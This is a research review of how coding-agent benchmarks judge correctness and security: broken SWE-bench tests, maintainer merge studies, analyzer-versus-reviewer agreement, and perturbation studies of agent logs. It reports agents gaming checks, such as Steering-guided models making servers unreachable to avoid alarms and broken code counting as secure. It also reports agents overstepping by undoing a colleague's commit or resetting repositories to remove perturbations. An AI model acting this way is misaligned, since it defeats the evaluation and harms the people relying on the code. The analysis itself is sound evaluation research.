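OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 of its 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8 percent, they checked for functionality that the task didn't mention. The other faulty tasks had different problems.

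The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing. But it represents 82 tasks, so at least 16 percent of the benchmark is faulty. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated the share at between 5 and 10 percent.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own judgment before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent of the public tasks. A parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. In both reviews, "broken" tasks included those with tests that were too weak or too strict.

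A model can sometimes pass a broken task. The best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3 percent, so if 34.1 percent of the tasks are broken, that model passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14 percent of all tasks. It may have benefited from weak tests, or guessed or remembered details the task left out.

Aggarwal and Hu looked only for tests that are too strict. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the description and tests for each task, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On 206 tasks whose status was already known, this method flagged 89 percent of those with overly strict tests and 4 percent of the sound ones.

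Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the tests for the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61 percent now passed. Some of those patches are probably wrong, because loosening a test can also let incorrect code pass. When they made Claude loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the failed patches passed.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the benchmark, reports a broader automatic audit that flagged 387 of the 731 tasks for engineers to revise, for reasons including difficulty and opportunities to cheat.

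| Audit | Tasks covered | Who judged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | At least six engineers per task | 59% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Verified | All 500 | Two language models | 23% |
| OpenAI, Pro | All 731, after an automatic filter | Five engineers per filtered task | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Pro | All 731 | Two language models | 35% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | All 731 | Automatic audit | 53% |

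The two estimates of about a third for SWE-bench Pro agree less closely than they appear to, because OpenAI's figure includes weak tests and the other does not. The share of faulty tasks also differs from the share of wrong verdicts. Four of the supposedly sound tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged do require an unstated detail, such as an exact error message, but nearly all of the leading agents make the expected choice and pass.

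Estimating how often a benchmark's tests give the wrong verdict requires checking individual patches. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark, did this for SWE-bench Pro. Datacurve randomly selected 30 tasks, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge the patches. By this measure, the benchmark accepted wrong patches 8.5 percent of the time and rejected correct ones 24 percent of the time. The judge's mistakes affect both figures.

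### Wrong behavior and patches that nobody would merge

The maintainers of a software project may reject a working patch because it is hard to read, doesn't follow the project's conventions or changes more code than necessary.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Five language models had written these patches for 95 tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

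The maintainers accepted 68 percent of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their pass rates, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 47 human patches, which gives the human rate a 95 percent confidence interval of about 54 to 80 percent. An acceptance rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent when divided by 0.68, but dividing by other values in that interval could give anything from 43 to 63 percent.

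Each rejection came with a main reason: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor quality. Only the first two mean that the patch behaves wrongly, so a robustness study should count them separately from poor quality. If a perturbation leads an agent to write clumsier code that still works, fewer patches will be fit to merge, even though the number of correct patches hasn't changed.

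METR also looked for false fails. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task, or 3.7 percent. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a higher share of tasks, 23 percent, but they asked whether any reasonable fix would fail, while METR counted a patch as valid only if a maintainer would merge it. With only 27 tasks, the true share in METR's study could also be as high as 19 percent.

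### Judging one output by hand

Experienced reviewers often disagree. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judgments for each. All five agreed on only 118 of the patches. A fixed procedure makes such judgments easier to check:

1. Fix the specification. This includes everything in the original prompt and any convention that a competent developer would infer from the surrounding code. The developers' own fix shows what they had in mind, but other fixes may be just as good.
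2. Write the criteria before reading any output. They should cover the required behavior, the edge cases, what must stay the same, and whether speed matters.
3. Hide whether the output came from the original or the perturbed input, and whether it passed the tests.
4. Try to build an input on which the output fails, and run it.
5. Record "undetermined" if the specification doesn't settle the matter.

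Hiding the condition from reviewers is easy if the perturbation changed only the prompt, since they can judge every output against the original wording. It is harder if the perturbation changed the code, because renamed variables or planted lines may show up in the patch. In that case, reviewers can record a guess about which condition each output came from. If they are right much more often than chance, the hiding didn't work.

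METR told its maintainers that the patches had passed automatic tests, partly because the maintainers couldn't run the tests themselves. That was reasonable for a study of merge decisions, but a reviewer whose job is to check the tests shouldn't know whether a patch passed them.

A verdict of "wrong" is much stronger if it comes with an input that anyone can run. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used this principle to audit 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used for training. Two language models did most of the auditing, and they had to support each reported error with either a fix that overly strict tests wrongly rejected or a counterexample that exposed a faulty patch when the tests were too weak. The audit found overly strict tests in 1,091 tasks, almost half.

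Copilot's second method illustrates the last two steps. If a molecule has a single atom at (2, 3) in two dimensions and (−5, 1, 4) in three, the developers' method moves the two-dimensional position to (0, 0). Copilot's method subtracts the smallest x and y across both kinds of position, −5 and 1, so it moves the two-dimensional position to (7, 2). The two methods therefore differ even in the coordinates that both were supposed to move.

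Whether Copilot's result is wrong depends on the specification. If the two-dimensional coordinates must start at zero, (7, 2) is wrong. If the task is only to remove negative coordinates, Copilot's result is acceptable, and the developers' method arguably does too little because it leaves the −5 in place. If the description fits both readings, the right verdict is "undetermined".

Such cases can be common. In the PatchDiff study, reviewers examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and were uncertain about the other 51. The share of incorrect patches is 29 percent if all the uncertain ones are correct and 95 percent if none are. Leaving them out gives a single figure, 85 percent, but ignores two-thirds of the sample. Researchers should therefore report how many patches were judged incorrect, correct and uncertain.

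### Alternatives to reading by hand

Generating more tests is the most common alternative. If the outputs stay the same, adding tests can only turn passes into fails, so it can remove false passes or create new false fails, but it can't remove existing false fails. The SWE-ABS project strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. Its creators had first checked all 500 tasks by hand, and revised or removed the new tests in 53 of them because those tests depended on details of the developers' fix.

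The stronger tests still misjudged some patches. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) checked 90 patches for Django that had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 60 of them, but eight of those were correct. In seven cases the test required an unstated detail, and in the eighth the test was broken. The stronger tests accepted the other 30, but three of those fail on an input that no test used.

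Writing good tests from scratch is harder still. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluated AI-generated tests on 619 tasks. Wu and colleagues report that the best system's tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix for 59 percent of the tasks. Its tests did this and also matched the official tests' results on every sampled patch for only 9 percent of the tasks.

Researchers can also run the generated code and a reference program on many random inputs and compare the results. One study that Wu and colleagues review did this for 638 patches to Java projects. It flagged 274 of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled wrong, and 16 of the 257 labelled correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of those 16 had been mislabelled and six were false alarms, some of them caused by random inputs that the program was never meant to handle.

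This method found errors that human reviewers had missed, but it depends on a reliable reference. Rabbi and colleagues had to change between 30 and 50 of the 164 reference solutions in each language, many because they failed on edge cases. The method also can't distinguish a mistake from a legitimate difference, such as the two ways of handling an invalid date in Django, so someone still has to read the specification.

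Language models are cheap enough to judge every output and can take the specification into account, but their verdicts depend on the model and its instructions. In Aggarwal and Hu's study, GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18 percent of the sound tasks, compared with 4 percent when Claude Opus 5.5 also had to flag them. Rerunning the same judges with the same instructions changed the verdict on 6 of 138 tasks. Replacing the detailed instructions with a single paragraph lowered the share of overly strict tasks they flagged from 81 to 72 percent.

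Those figures are for judging tasks, so a judge of individual outputs needs its own check against hand verdicts. In a robustness study, that check should cover both the original and the perturbed condition. If the judge rejects correct code more often when the variable names are unusual, for example, its verdicts will show a drop in correctness where there is none.

A machine-checked proof can cover every input that its statement describes, which no number of tests can do. For example, it might show that no input up to a set size can make a program crash with a memory error. Such proofs used to take years of expert work, but language models have greatly reduced the effort.

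A proof about a program establishes only the property it states. A program proven never to crash with a memory error can still return the wrong answer. A function that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that a sorting function return a list in order, so the statement to be proved must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Someone would have to decide what happens to the three-dimensional positions before stating what Copilot's second method should do.

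## How to judge whether generated code is insecure

Code can pass every test of its behavior and still be open to attack. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to write image-library code that reads the dimensions of a GIF file. In four setups, the code passed all the tests, but a GIF with a width of zero triggered a security bug in every run. In another setup, the model was also given a reader for a different image format that rejected images with a width of zero. The model copied that check, and its code was safe in every run.

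Researchers use four kinds of judge to find such flaws:

| Judge | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyzer | Searches the code for risky patterns without running it | Flaws that match no rule |
| Security test | Runs the code on chosen inputs and checks for unsafe behavior | Weaknesses that nobody wrote a test for |
| Live exploit | Attacks the running program and looks for a definite effect, such as a crash | Other attacks, and any flaw in a program that won't start |
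| Person or language model | Reads the code | Subtle flaws, especially ones the reader wasn't looking for |

A static analyzer can also flag something the task requires, because its rules don't account for the task. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviews 246 analyzers from the research literature. Together the analyzers cover 161 types of weakness, but most concentrate on a few familiar ones, such as injection flaws and memory errors, and the vulnerabilities they find are rarely exploitable.

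Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, looked for flaws that analyzers miss. They collected 1,355 Python files from security datasets and kept the 654 in which neither Bandit nor Semgrep found anything. A language model suggested weaknesses in 235 of these files and then tried to exploit them in a sealed container. It at least partly confirmed a flaw in 95 files, or 14.5 percent of the 654. The flaws it often confirmed included predictable random numbers (CWE-338) and password hashes that are too quick to compute (CWE-916). The 14.5 percent doesn't apply to ordinary generated code, because the datasets consist largely of code meant to be vulnerable. Even for these files, the figure could be too low because the model attacked only flaws it had suggested, or too high because it wrote its own attacks and judged whether they had worked.

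A successful exploit is the strongest evidence of the four, since anyone can repeat it. A failed exploit is much weaker evidence that the code is secure. Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of the exploit for each of 40 tasks, for instance by encoding the malicious input differently, and these variants broke 7.3 percent of the code that had withstood the original attack.

Exploits need checking too. Yu and colleagues required each exploit to succeed on the vulnerable version of a project and fail on the repaired version, and both versions had to pass the functional tests. To make sure the checks didn't favor one design, a reviewer also wrote another secure solution for each task before seeing the official repair. These solutions passed for 143 of the 145 tasks. Finally, the team tried code that refuses every request, which is safe but useless. They had to strengthen the tests for six tasks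 to reject it.

### Two analyzers against hand review

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared Semgrep and CodeQL with human reviewers on 1,080 Python programs. GPT-4o wrote ten programs for each of 108 tasks, criticizing and revising its own code. Each task targeted one type of weakness, and the reviewers checked only for that type. They judged 61 percent of the programs secure. Semgrep flagged nothing in 60 percent of the programs, and CodeQL flagged nothing in 80 percent. By these totals, Semgrep looks almost perfect and CodeQL far too lenient.

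The results for individual programs look very different, and we can rebuild them from the published precision and recall. The reviewers found the weakness in 39 percent of the programs, or about 421. Semgrep had a recall of 0.54, so it flagged about 227 of these. Its precision was 0.52, so it must have flagged about 437 programs in total, 210 of them wrongly. CodeQL had a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67. The same steps give:

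| Reviewers' verdict and tool's result | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure, flagged | 227 | 143 |
| Insecure, not flagged | 194 | 278 |
| Secure, flagged | 210 | 70 |
| Secure, not flagged | 449 | 589 |
| Agreement with the reviewers | 63% | 68% |

Semgrep's total is about right only because its 210 false alarms roughly cancel its 194 misses, much as gains and losses can cancel in a pass rate. A tool that never raised an alarm would have agreed with the reviewers on 61 percent of the programs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.22 for Semgrep and 0.26 for CodeQL.

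The paper's text gives different agreement figures, 65 percent for Semgrep and 61 percent for CodeQL, without explaining the calculation. Rounding can't account for the difference, because any unrounded values consistent with the published precision and recall put Semgrep below 64 percent and CodeQL at 67 percent or more. The rebuilt tables are more believable because they also reproduce the shares of 60 and 80 percent that the tools marked secure. In these tables, CodeQL agreed with the reviewers more often than Semgrep did, which reverses the ranking in the text.

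Combining the tools helps only a little. Counting a program as insecure only if both tools flagged it raised precision to 0.76 but lowered recall to 0.30. At least one tool therefore flagged 58 percent of the insecure programs (0.54 + 0.34 − 0.30), and both missed the other 42 percent.

One insecure program that went undetected was supposed to redirect visitors only to pages on `example.com`. It checked the address against a search pattern but never checked the destination's domain name separately. An address beginning with `example.com@evil.com` might get through, and a browser would treat the part before the @ sign as a username and go to `evil.com`. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure. When the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects, the model found the problem and fixed it.

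Some of the false alarms in the table may be real flaws. Both tools often reported weaknesses other than the one a task was designed around, and nobody checked those reports. If the published precision counts them as false alarms, it may understate how often the tools were right.

### Why other studies reach different verdicts

CodeQL did much better in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), where Sun, Zhang and colleagues tried to make models write safer code by changing a small part of the models' parameters. They used CodeQL to score the results and checked 40 outputs by hand, half of which CodeQL had flagged. CodeQL had classified 37 correctly. Its one false alarm was for code that writes a number between 0 and 1, with two decimals, into a 100-character buffer, which is too large for the number to overflow. It also missed two flaws, one of them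 in code that requests memory and uses it without checking whether the request succeeded.

| | Firouzi and Ghafari | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL's alarms that were right | 67% | 19 of 20 |
| Outputs that CodeQL passed but reviewers judged insecure | 32% | 2 of 20 |

With only 20 outputs, the true share of insecure code among those that CodeQL passed could be from 1 to 32 percent, so the studies don't clearly conflict about missed flaws. But the difference in false alarms is large enough that it's unlikely to be due to chance.

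At the other extreme, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, found analyzers nearly useless on two benchmarks. They ran Semgrep and Bandit on programs that worked, and compared the alarms with a separate judge for each benchmark:

- SecEvalPlus has 140 short tasks with security tests.
- BaxBench has web applications that researchers attack with live exploits. The study used 84 tasks in Python.
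- RiskyPy has 73 tasks, and a language model judged the security of the solutions.

The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models tested, were:

| Benchmark | Working programs that were insecure | Flagged programs that were insecure | Insecure programs that the analyzers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
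| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93.8% |

An alarm is informative only if flagged programs are insecure more often than working programs in general. On BaxBench, this model's flagged programs were insecure slightly less often, so an alarm gave the researchers almost no information. Alarms were slightly informative for Qwen2.5-72B, where 68 percent of the flagged programs were exploitable, compared with 61 percent of all working programs. On SecEvalPlus, the analyzers flagged only 4.2 to 5.6 percent of the insecure working programs, depending on the model. The 75 percent precision in the table is less impressive than it looks, because it is based on 12 alarms and 62 percent of the programs were insecure anyway.

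Much of the disagreement with Sun and colleagues comes from testing different types of weakness. They used 41 CodeQL rules, 12 of them written for particular scenarios in their benchmark. Earlier researchers had checked the rules by hand and found two errors, which CodeQL's developers corrected. But many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus match no pattern that an analyzer could search for. On BaxBench, the most frequent alarm concerns a server that accepts connections from other machines. The task requires this, so the alarm mostly shows that the model followed its instructions.

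The choice of samples also affects an analyzer's measured recall. RiskyPy includes a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model-written solution to it, which almost guarantees that the two analyzers will have high recall on the dataset. Their alarms are still not informative, because they flagged 90 percent of DeepSeek's working programs, secure or not.

Sun and colleagues sampled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, which raised the recall they measured. They report a recall of 90.5 percent because CodeQL flagged 19 of the 21 insecure outputs in the sample. But CodeQL left about 70 percent of the unmodified models' outputs unflagged. If 95 percent of flagged outputs and 10 percent of unflagged outputs are insecure, its recall on all the outputs would be about 80 percent. At the same rates, if it left 90 percent of outputs unflagged, its recall would be only 51 percent, because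 the missed flaws would come from a much larger group.

The studies also established ground truth in different ways. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one weakness per program. An exploit tests one particular attack, so an alarm about a real flaw counts as false if no exploit targets that flaw. Security tests can be too strict, like functional tests that require unstated details, which may partly explain why 62 to 87 percent of the working programs failed on SecEvalPlus. Sun and colleagues' inspectors may have been swayed by CodeQL's results if they knew them.

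Yu and colleagues reduced some of these differences by matching the analyzer's rules to the weakness that each exploit targets. They used CodeQL and Joern, another analyzer, and counted only alarms about the code that the model had written. The alarms had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.60, measured against the exploits. That is better than on BaxBench, but the analyzers and the exploits still disagreed on 36.8 percent of 28,984 working programs, with a kappa of 0.25. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the programs were exploitable, so an alarm raised the chance of a real flaw only from 75 to 87 percent. Which methods performed best in the study also depended on whether the researchers used the analyzers or the exploits to judge the code.

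A researcher therefore can't assume that an analyzer's accuracy in one study will hold in another. As with a model judge, the researcher needs to check the analyzer's results by hand in both conditions of a robustness study.

### When reviewers disagree

Human verdicts depend on what the reviewers look for. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, a second reviewer independently read one program for each of the 108 tasks. The two reviewers' verdicts had a kappa of 0.94, which corresponds to about three disagreements.

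Lunghi and colleagues had two software engineering experts judge 50 RiskyPy programs, and kappa was only 0.36. These experts had to decide whether a program contained any vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of the task. Their verdicts were:

| | Second expert: secure | Second expert: insecure |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: secure | 15 | 15 |
| First expert: insecure | 2 | 18 |

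They agreed on 33 of the 50 programs, so the observed agreement is 0.66. The first expert called 60 percent of the programs secure and the second called 34 percent secure. By chance, they would agree on

0.60 × 0.34 + 0.40 × 0.66 = 0.468

of the programs. Kappa is therefore (0.66 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468), or about 0.36.

The experts disagreed mostly about how strict to be. In 15 of the 17 disputed cases, the first expert accepted a program that the second rejected. If both had been equally strict, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 400 comparisons. The difference in strictness also limited kappa to at most 0.51. Given how many programs each expert accepted, they had to disagree on at least 13, even if they had ranked the programs in the same order of risk.

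The 26-point difference between the experts is larger than most robustness drops. If one expert had judged the outputs from the original prompts and the other had judged those from the reworded prompts, the study could have found a large effect of rewording that came entirely from the reviewers. The same people should therefore judge both sets of outputs, without knowing which version of the prompt produced each one.

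Asking reviewers about one named weakness improves agreement, but a program that Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers called secure may still contain a different flaw. Reviewers who look for any flaw can make their verdicts easier to compare by agreeing in advance on what an attacker can control and whether a missing safeguard counts as a flaw when nobody has shown a working attack.

Lunghi and colleagues used the same 50 programs to check the language model that judges RiskyPy. It agreed with the two experts on 74 and 72 percent of the programs, more often than they agreed with each other. That comparison favors the model because any verdict matches one of the experts when they disagree. Random verdicts would match each expert on half of the disputed programs on average, while the experts agree with each other on none of them. The 33 programs on which the experts agreed are more informative.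 The model gave the same verdict as the experts on 28 of them and contradicted both on the other five.

### Broken code that counts as secure

A program that crashes as soon as it starts has nothing for an exploit to attack, and an analyzer may find no risky pattern in it. Code that doesn't work can therefore raise a model's security score.

Tessa and colleagues measured this effect on CodeSecEval, the collection of Python tasks that includes SecEvalPlus. They audited SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, a method that repeatedly revises the prompt until an analyzer finds no more weaknesses. They compared the share of outputs that CodeQL passed with the share that passed tests of both behavior and security:

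| Method | CodeQL finds nothing | Passes the tests | Ratio | Does not run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 11.4 | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 21.6 | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 7.4 | 60.0% |

CodeQL's figure was 7.4 to 21.6 times the share of outputs that were both secure and working. The ratios are large partly because few outputs passed the tests. PromSec has the lowest ratio but the largest gap between the two figures, at 85 percentage points.

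In one case, PromSec had to complete a function that reads data from a web request. The data was in the request's `form` attribute, but the generated code called a nonexistent `get` method, so the function crashed. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all judged the code secure, which was right in the sense that it contained no recognizable vulnerability.

CodeQL raised no alarms on 66.3 percent of SVEN's outputs, but only 5.8 percent passed the tests. Code that didn't run correctly explains only part of this gap. It made up 46.0 percent of the outputs, so even if none of it raised an alarm, at least 20.3 percent of the outputs ran correctly and had no alarms. Subtracting the 5.8 percent that passed the tests leaves at least 14.5 percent that ran and had no alarms but failed a test. The failed test could have concerned either behavior or security, so these may not all be missed vulnerabilities.

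Tessa and colleagues also report a stricter score, which is supposed to count only outputs that pass CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the tests. The published values are 7.0 percent for SVEN, 10.2 percent for SafeCoder and 15.5 percent for PromSec. These can't be right, because they are higher than the share of outputs that passed the tests alone. The test results in the table are safer to use.

The remedy is to count an output only if it works and is secure. The combined rate is

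combined rate = (outputs that are both functional and secure) / (all outputs)

With one output per task, this is the share of tasks that the model solves securely. Outputs that are broken, empty or missing stay in the denominator. Sun and colleagues' main security score, by contrast, is

security ratio = (outputs in which CodeQL finds nothing) / (outputs that compile, without duplicates)

so a method that produces more code that doesn't compile can keep the same score or even improve it.

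Researchers can't calculate the combined rate, the share of outputs that both work and are secure, from separate averages. If 60 percent of a model's outputs work and 60 percent are secure, the combined rate could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent. Sun and colleagues take the harmonic mean of their security ratio and the HumanEval pass rate, which would be 60 percent in all of these cases. The harmonic mean also mixes results from two different sets of tasks. Sun and colleagues later used CodeGuard+, a benchmark that checks security and behavior on the same programs, and made the combined rate their main measure there.

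On BaxBench, Lunghi and colleagues found a case where a security score and the combined rate moved in opposite directions. They tested a method called Steering, which interrupts the model when Semgrep raises an alarm, removes the flagged code and adds a warning to the prompt. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the results were:

| | Without Steering | With Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that an exploit broke | 32.1% | 22.2% |
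| Applications that worked | 65.9% | 48.0% |
| Combined rate | 38.9% | 28.6% |

Steering made the applications safer when judged by exploits alone. But in 79 of 83 cases across all three models, the model responded to the alarm about outside connections by making the server unreachable, even though the prompt told it to put the task first. Neither the functional tests nor the exploits could then reach the application. With FDSP, a method that repairs code after an analyzer has checked it, no exploit succeeded against DeepSeek's applications, but only 2.4 percent of them worked.

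Using the same analyzer to guide a model and to score it causes a similar problem. Lunghi and colleagues compared guided and unguided models 12 times on RiskyPy. The share of working programs without alarms rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the combined rate rose significantly in only two when the language model judged security.

The combined rate doesn't show why an output failed, so Yu and colleagues sort outputs into four groups: code that doesn't build, code that fails a functional test, working code that the exploit breaks, and working code that withstands it. When a perturbation lowers the combined rate, the groups show whether programs that used to withstand the exploit now fail the functional test, which means the model has become worse at the task, or still work but have lost a safeguard.

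### Vulnerability rates after rewording

In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewording a prompt makes the resulting code less secure. They wrote prompts for 165 Python tasks at four levels of clarity, from a precise specification to a vague and partly contradictory request. None of the prompts mentioned security. They then reworded each prompt in two ways, once by changing words and sentence structure and once by changing the order of the information. Experts checked that both versions kept the meaning.

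They compared each program with an expert's list of risky functions and designs for the weakness in question, and counted a flaw only if the automatic check was more than 90 percent confident. They report the results for eight families of weakness. Averaging these gives the following vulnerability rates:

| Clarity of the prompt | Original | New wording | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 18.6% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
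| Mostly clear | 21.3% | 21.4% | 20.6% |
| Important details missing | 23.0% | 23.6% | 24.9% |
| Vague and contradictory | 33.8% | 33.2% | 33.5% |

Rewording changed the average by less than two percentage points at every level, while the vaguest prompts raised it by about 15 points compared with the precise ones. Individual families varied more, but the largest change after rewording was 5.6 points. Vagueness had the most effect on error handling, where the rate for the original prompts rose from 23 to 59 percent, and on access control, where it rose from 14 to 50 percent. A vague prompt doesn't specify which errors to expect or who should have access. This also makes it a different task from the precise prompt, so the increase doesn't measure robustness.

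All 96 published rates match whole numbers of insecure programs out of 32 per task for the original prompts and 23 per task for each rewording, so the two conditions may not include the same models or the same number of attempts. This makes the comparison between them less exact. The fixed totals are also hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that they left out code that didn't work, unless they replaced every failed program. If broken programs stayed in and counted as free of flaws, the rates are too low.

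As with pass rates, a stable average can also hide individual results that changed in opposite directions. A vulnerability rate correctly calculated for working code can stay the same even when robustness falls. Suppose 60 of 100 programs work before a rewording and 30 of those are insecure. Afterwards, 40 work and 20 of those are insecure. The vulnerability rate is 50 percent both times, but the share of all programs that both work and are secure has fallen from 30 to 20 percent.

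In Sun and colleagues' test of perturbed prompts, CodeQL passed 67.7 percent of the unmodified LLaMA-3.1-8B's outputs on the original prompts and 87.3 percent on the perturbed ones. The perturbations didn't necessarily make the code safer, because the original prompts cover nine types of weakness and the perturbed ones all come from a single SQL injection task. The study can compare methods on the perturbed prompts, but measuring a robustness drop would require a score for the SQL injection task with unperturbed prompts.

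The choice of judge can determine whether the pass rate drops. When Tessa and colleagues altered PromSec's prompts in two ways, CodeQL passed more than 99 percent of the outputs each time, slightly more than before the changes. But the share that passed the tests of behavior and security fell from 13.3 percent to 3.1 percent with one alteration and 4.8 percent with the other.

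## Reading failed runs to find out why they failed

When a coding agent fails a task, it leaves a log of its searches, edits and tests, often with its own comments. Reading the log can show where the work went wrong. It's harder to tell whether a perturbation caused the failure, because agents also fail on unperturbed code. Mahmud and colleagues combined pass rates with a close reading of 20 logs in their study of rewritten repositories.

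### What the counts showed

The study used 54 tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, so that performance had room to fall. Four models (Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B) attempted the tasks with two scaffolds. Mini-SWE agent gives the model a command line and one growing record of its work. OpenCode has separate tools for searching, reading and editing files, and its main agent can pass parts of the job to other agents. Each pairing of model and scaffold made 20 runs per task on the original code and 20 on rewritten versions.

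The rewriting always included the files that the developers' fix had changed, plus a random share of the others. Some versions also contained decoys, unused strings and methods with names taken from the problem description.

Pass rates fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, significantly in six. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three of the 26 tasks account for about two-thirds of that drop. They lost about 39 points each, while the other 23 lost about 2.5 points each on average.

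Of the 432 single-task comparisons, 14 showed a significant change, while chance alone would produce about 22. But the pass rate fell in 142 comparisons and rose in 80. If the rewriting had made no difference, falls and rises would have been equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times. The rewriting therefore probably did some harm overall, although the counts seldom show which tasks it affected.

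No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen had the smallest drop of the four models with mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) and the largest with OpenCode (5.2 points). Mahmud and colleagues call this a jagged robustness frontier and conclude that robustness depends on the model, scaffold and tasks together.

But chance could explain much of the reshuffling. If an agent solved each task 85 percent of the time, the standard error of its average drop over 28 tasks would be about two points. The error would be smaller if the agent always solved some of the tasks, but four equally robust models could still easily swap ranks between comparisons.

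The rewriting had a clearer effect on cost. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost more on the rewritten code in all eight combinations, by up to 23 percent. The number of steps rose by at most 9.9 percent, so more expensive steps accounted for much of the extra cost.

### Four patterns in 20 runs

The researchers picked 12 of the 20 runs by hand because they stood out. Three came from cases where results varied widely, three from cases with a large drop, and two from cases where the agent failed on only one of the 20 versions. The other four involved an unusual increase in steps, cost or files visited.

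To find the other eight, they had a language model examine 115 failed runs. For each run, the model received a list of the transformations and a condensed log, and predicted whether the transformations had affected the run. The researchers checked its output and then chose the eight to read. This is an efficient way to find possible mechanisms, but it favors runs that the perturbation appears to have harmed.

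Mahmud and colleagues describe four patterns:

- **Undoing the perturbation.** MiniMax undid the latest commit (a saved set of changes) in Qutebrowser, a web browser, before making its fix.
- **Searching the wrong place.** Planted strings misled Opus when it searched the code of Openlibrary, an online book catalogue.
- **"Fixing" the perturbed code.** In another Qutebrowser run, Opus worked out the value of conditions that are always true and simplified them in its patch. The extra edits made the patch larger and gave it more ways to fail.
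- **Blaming the perturbation for a failed test.** While Kimi was working on pytest, a tool for testing Python code, a test failed on code containing a split string. Kimi wrongly blamed the split string and submitted its incorrect patch without trying to repair it.

Reading the failed runs also revealed a problem unrelated to the rewriting. One task for NodeBB, a program for running online forums, requires a change that breaks an existing test, but the instructions forbid changing any tests. Qwen, Kimi and Opus kept editing, testing and rereading the task description. In a run that passed, the agent saw the same test fail but left its code unchanged. The result on this task therefore depends partly on how an agent handles contradictory instructions.

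### Passing by removing the perturbation

A pass rate doesn't distinguish between an agent that can work with rewritten code and one that gets rid of it. After MiniMax restored the old Qutebrowser code, it was working on the original task again. If a share r of runs do this early on and then succeed as often as they would have on the original, the measured drop is

measured drop = (1 − r) × drop among agents that keep the rewritten code

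assuming that the agents that undo the rewriting would otherwise have suffered the same drop as the rest. If a fifth of the runs undid the rewriting, a true drop of five points would appear as four.

Mahmud and colleagues don't report how often this happened in the main experiment. Before they limited the decoys to five terms and ten files per term, agents often reset the whole repository. The limits made the experiment workable but kept the decoys fairly mild. In ordinary use, undoing a colleague's latest commit could be a serious mistake even if all the tests pass.

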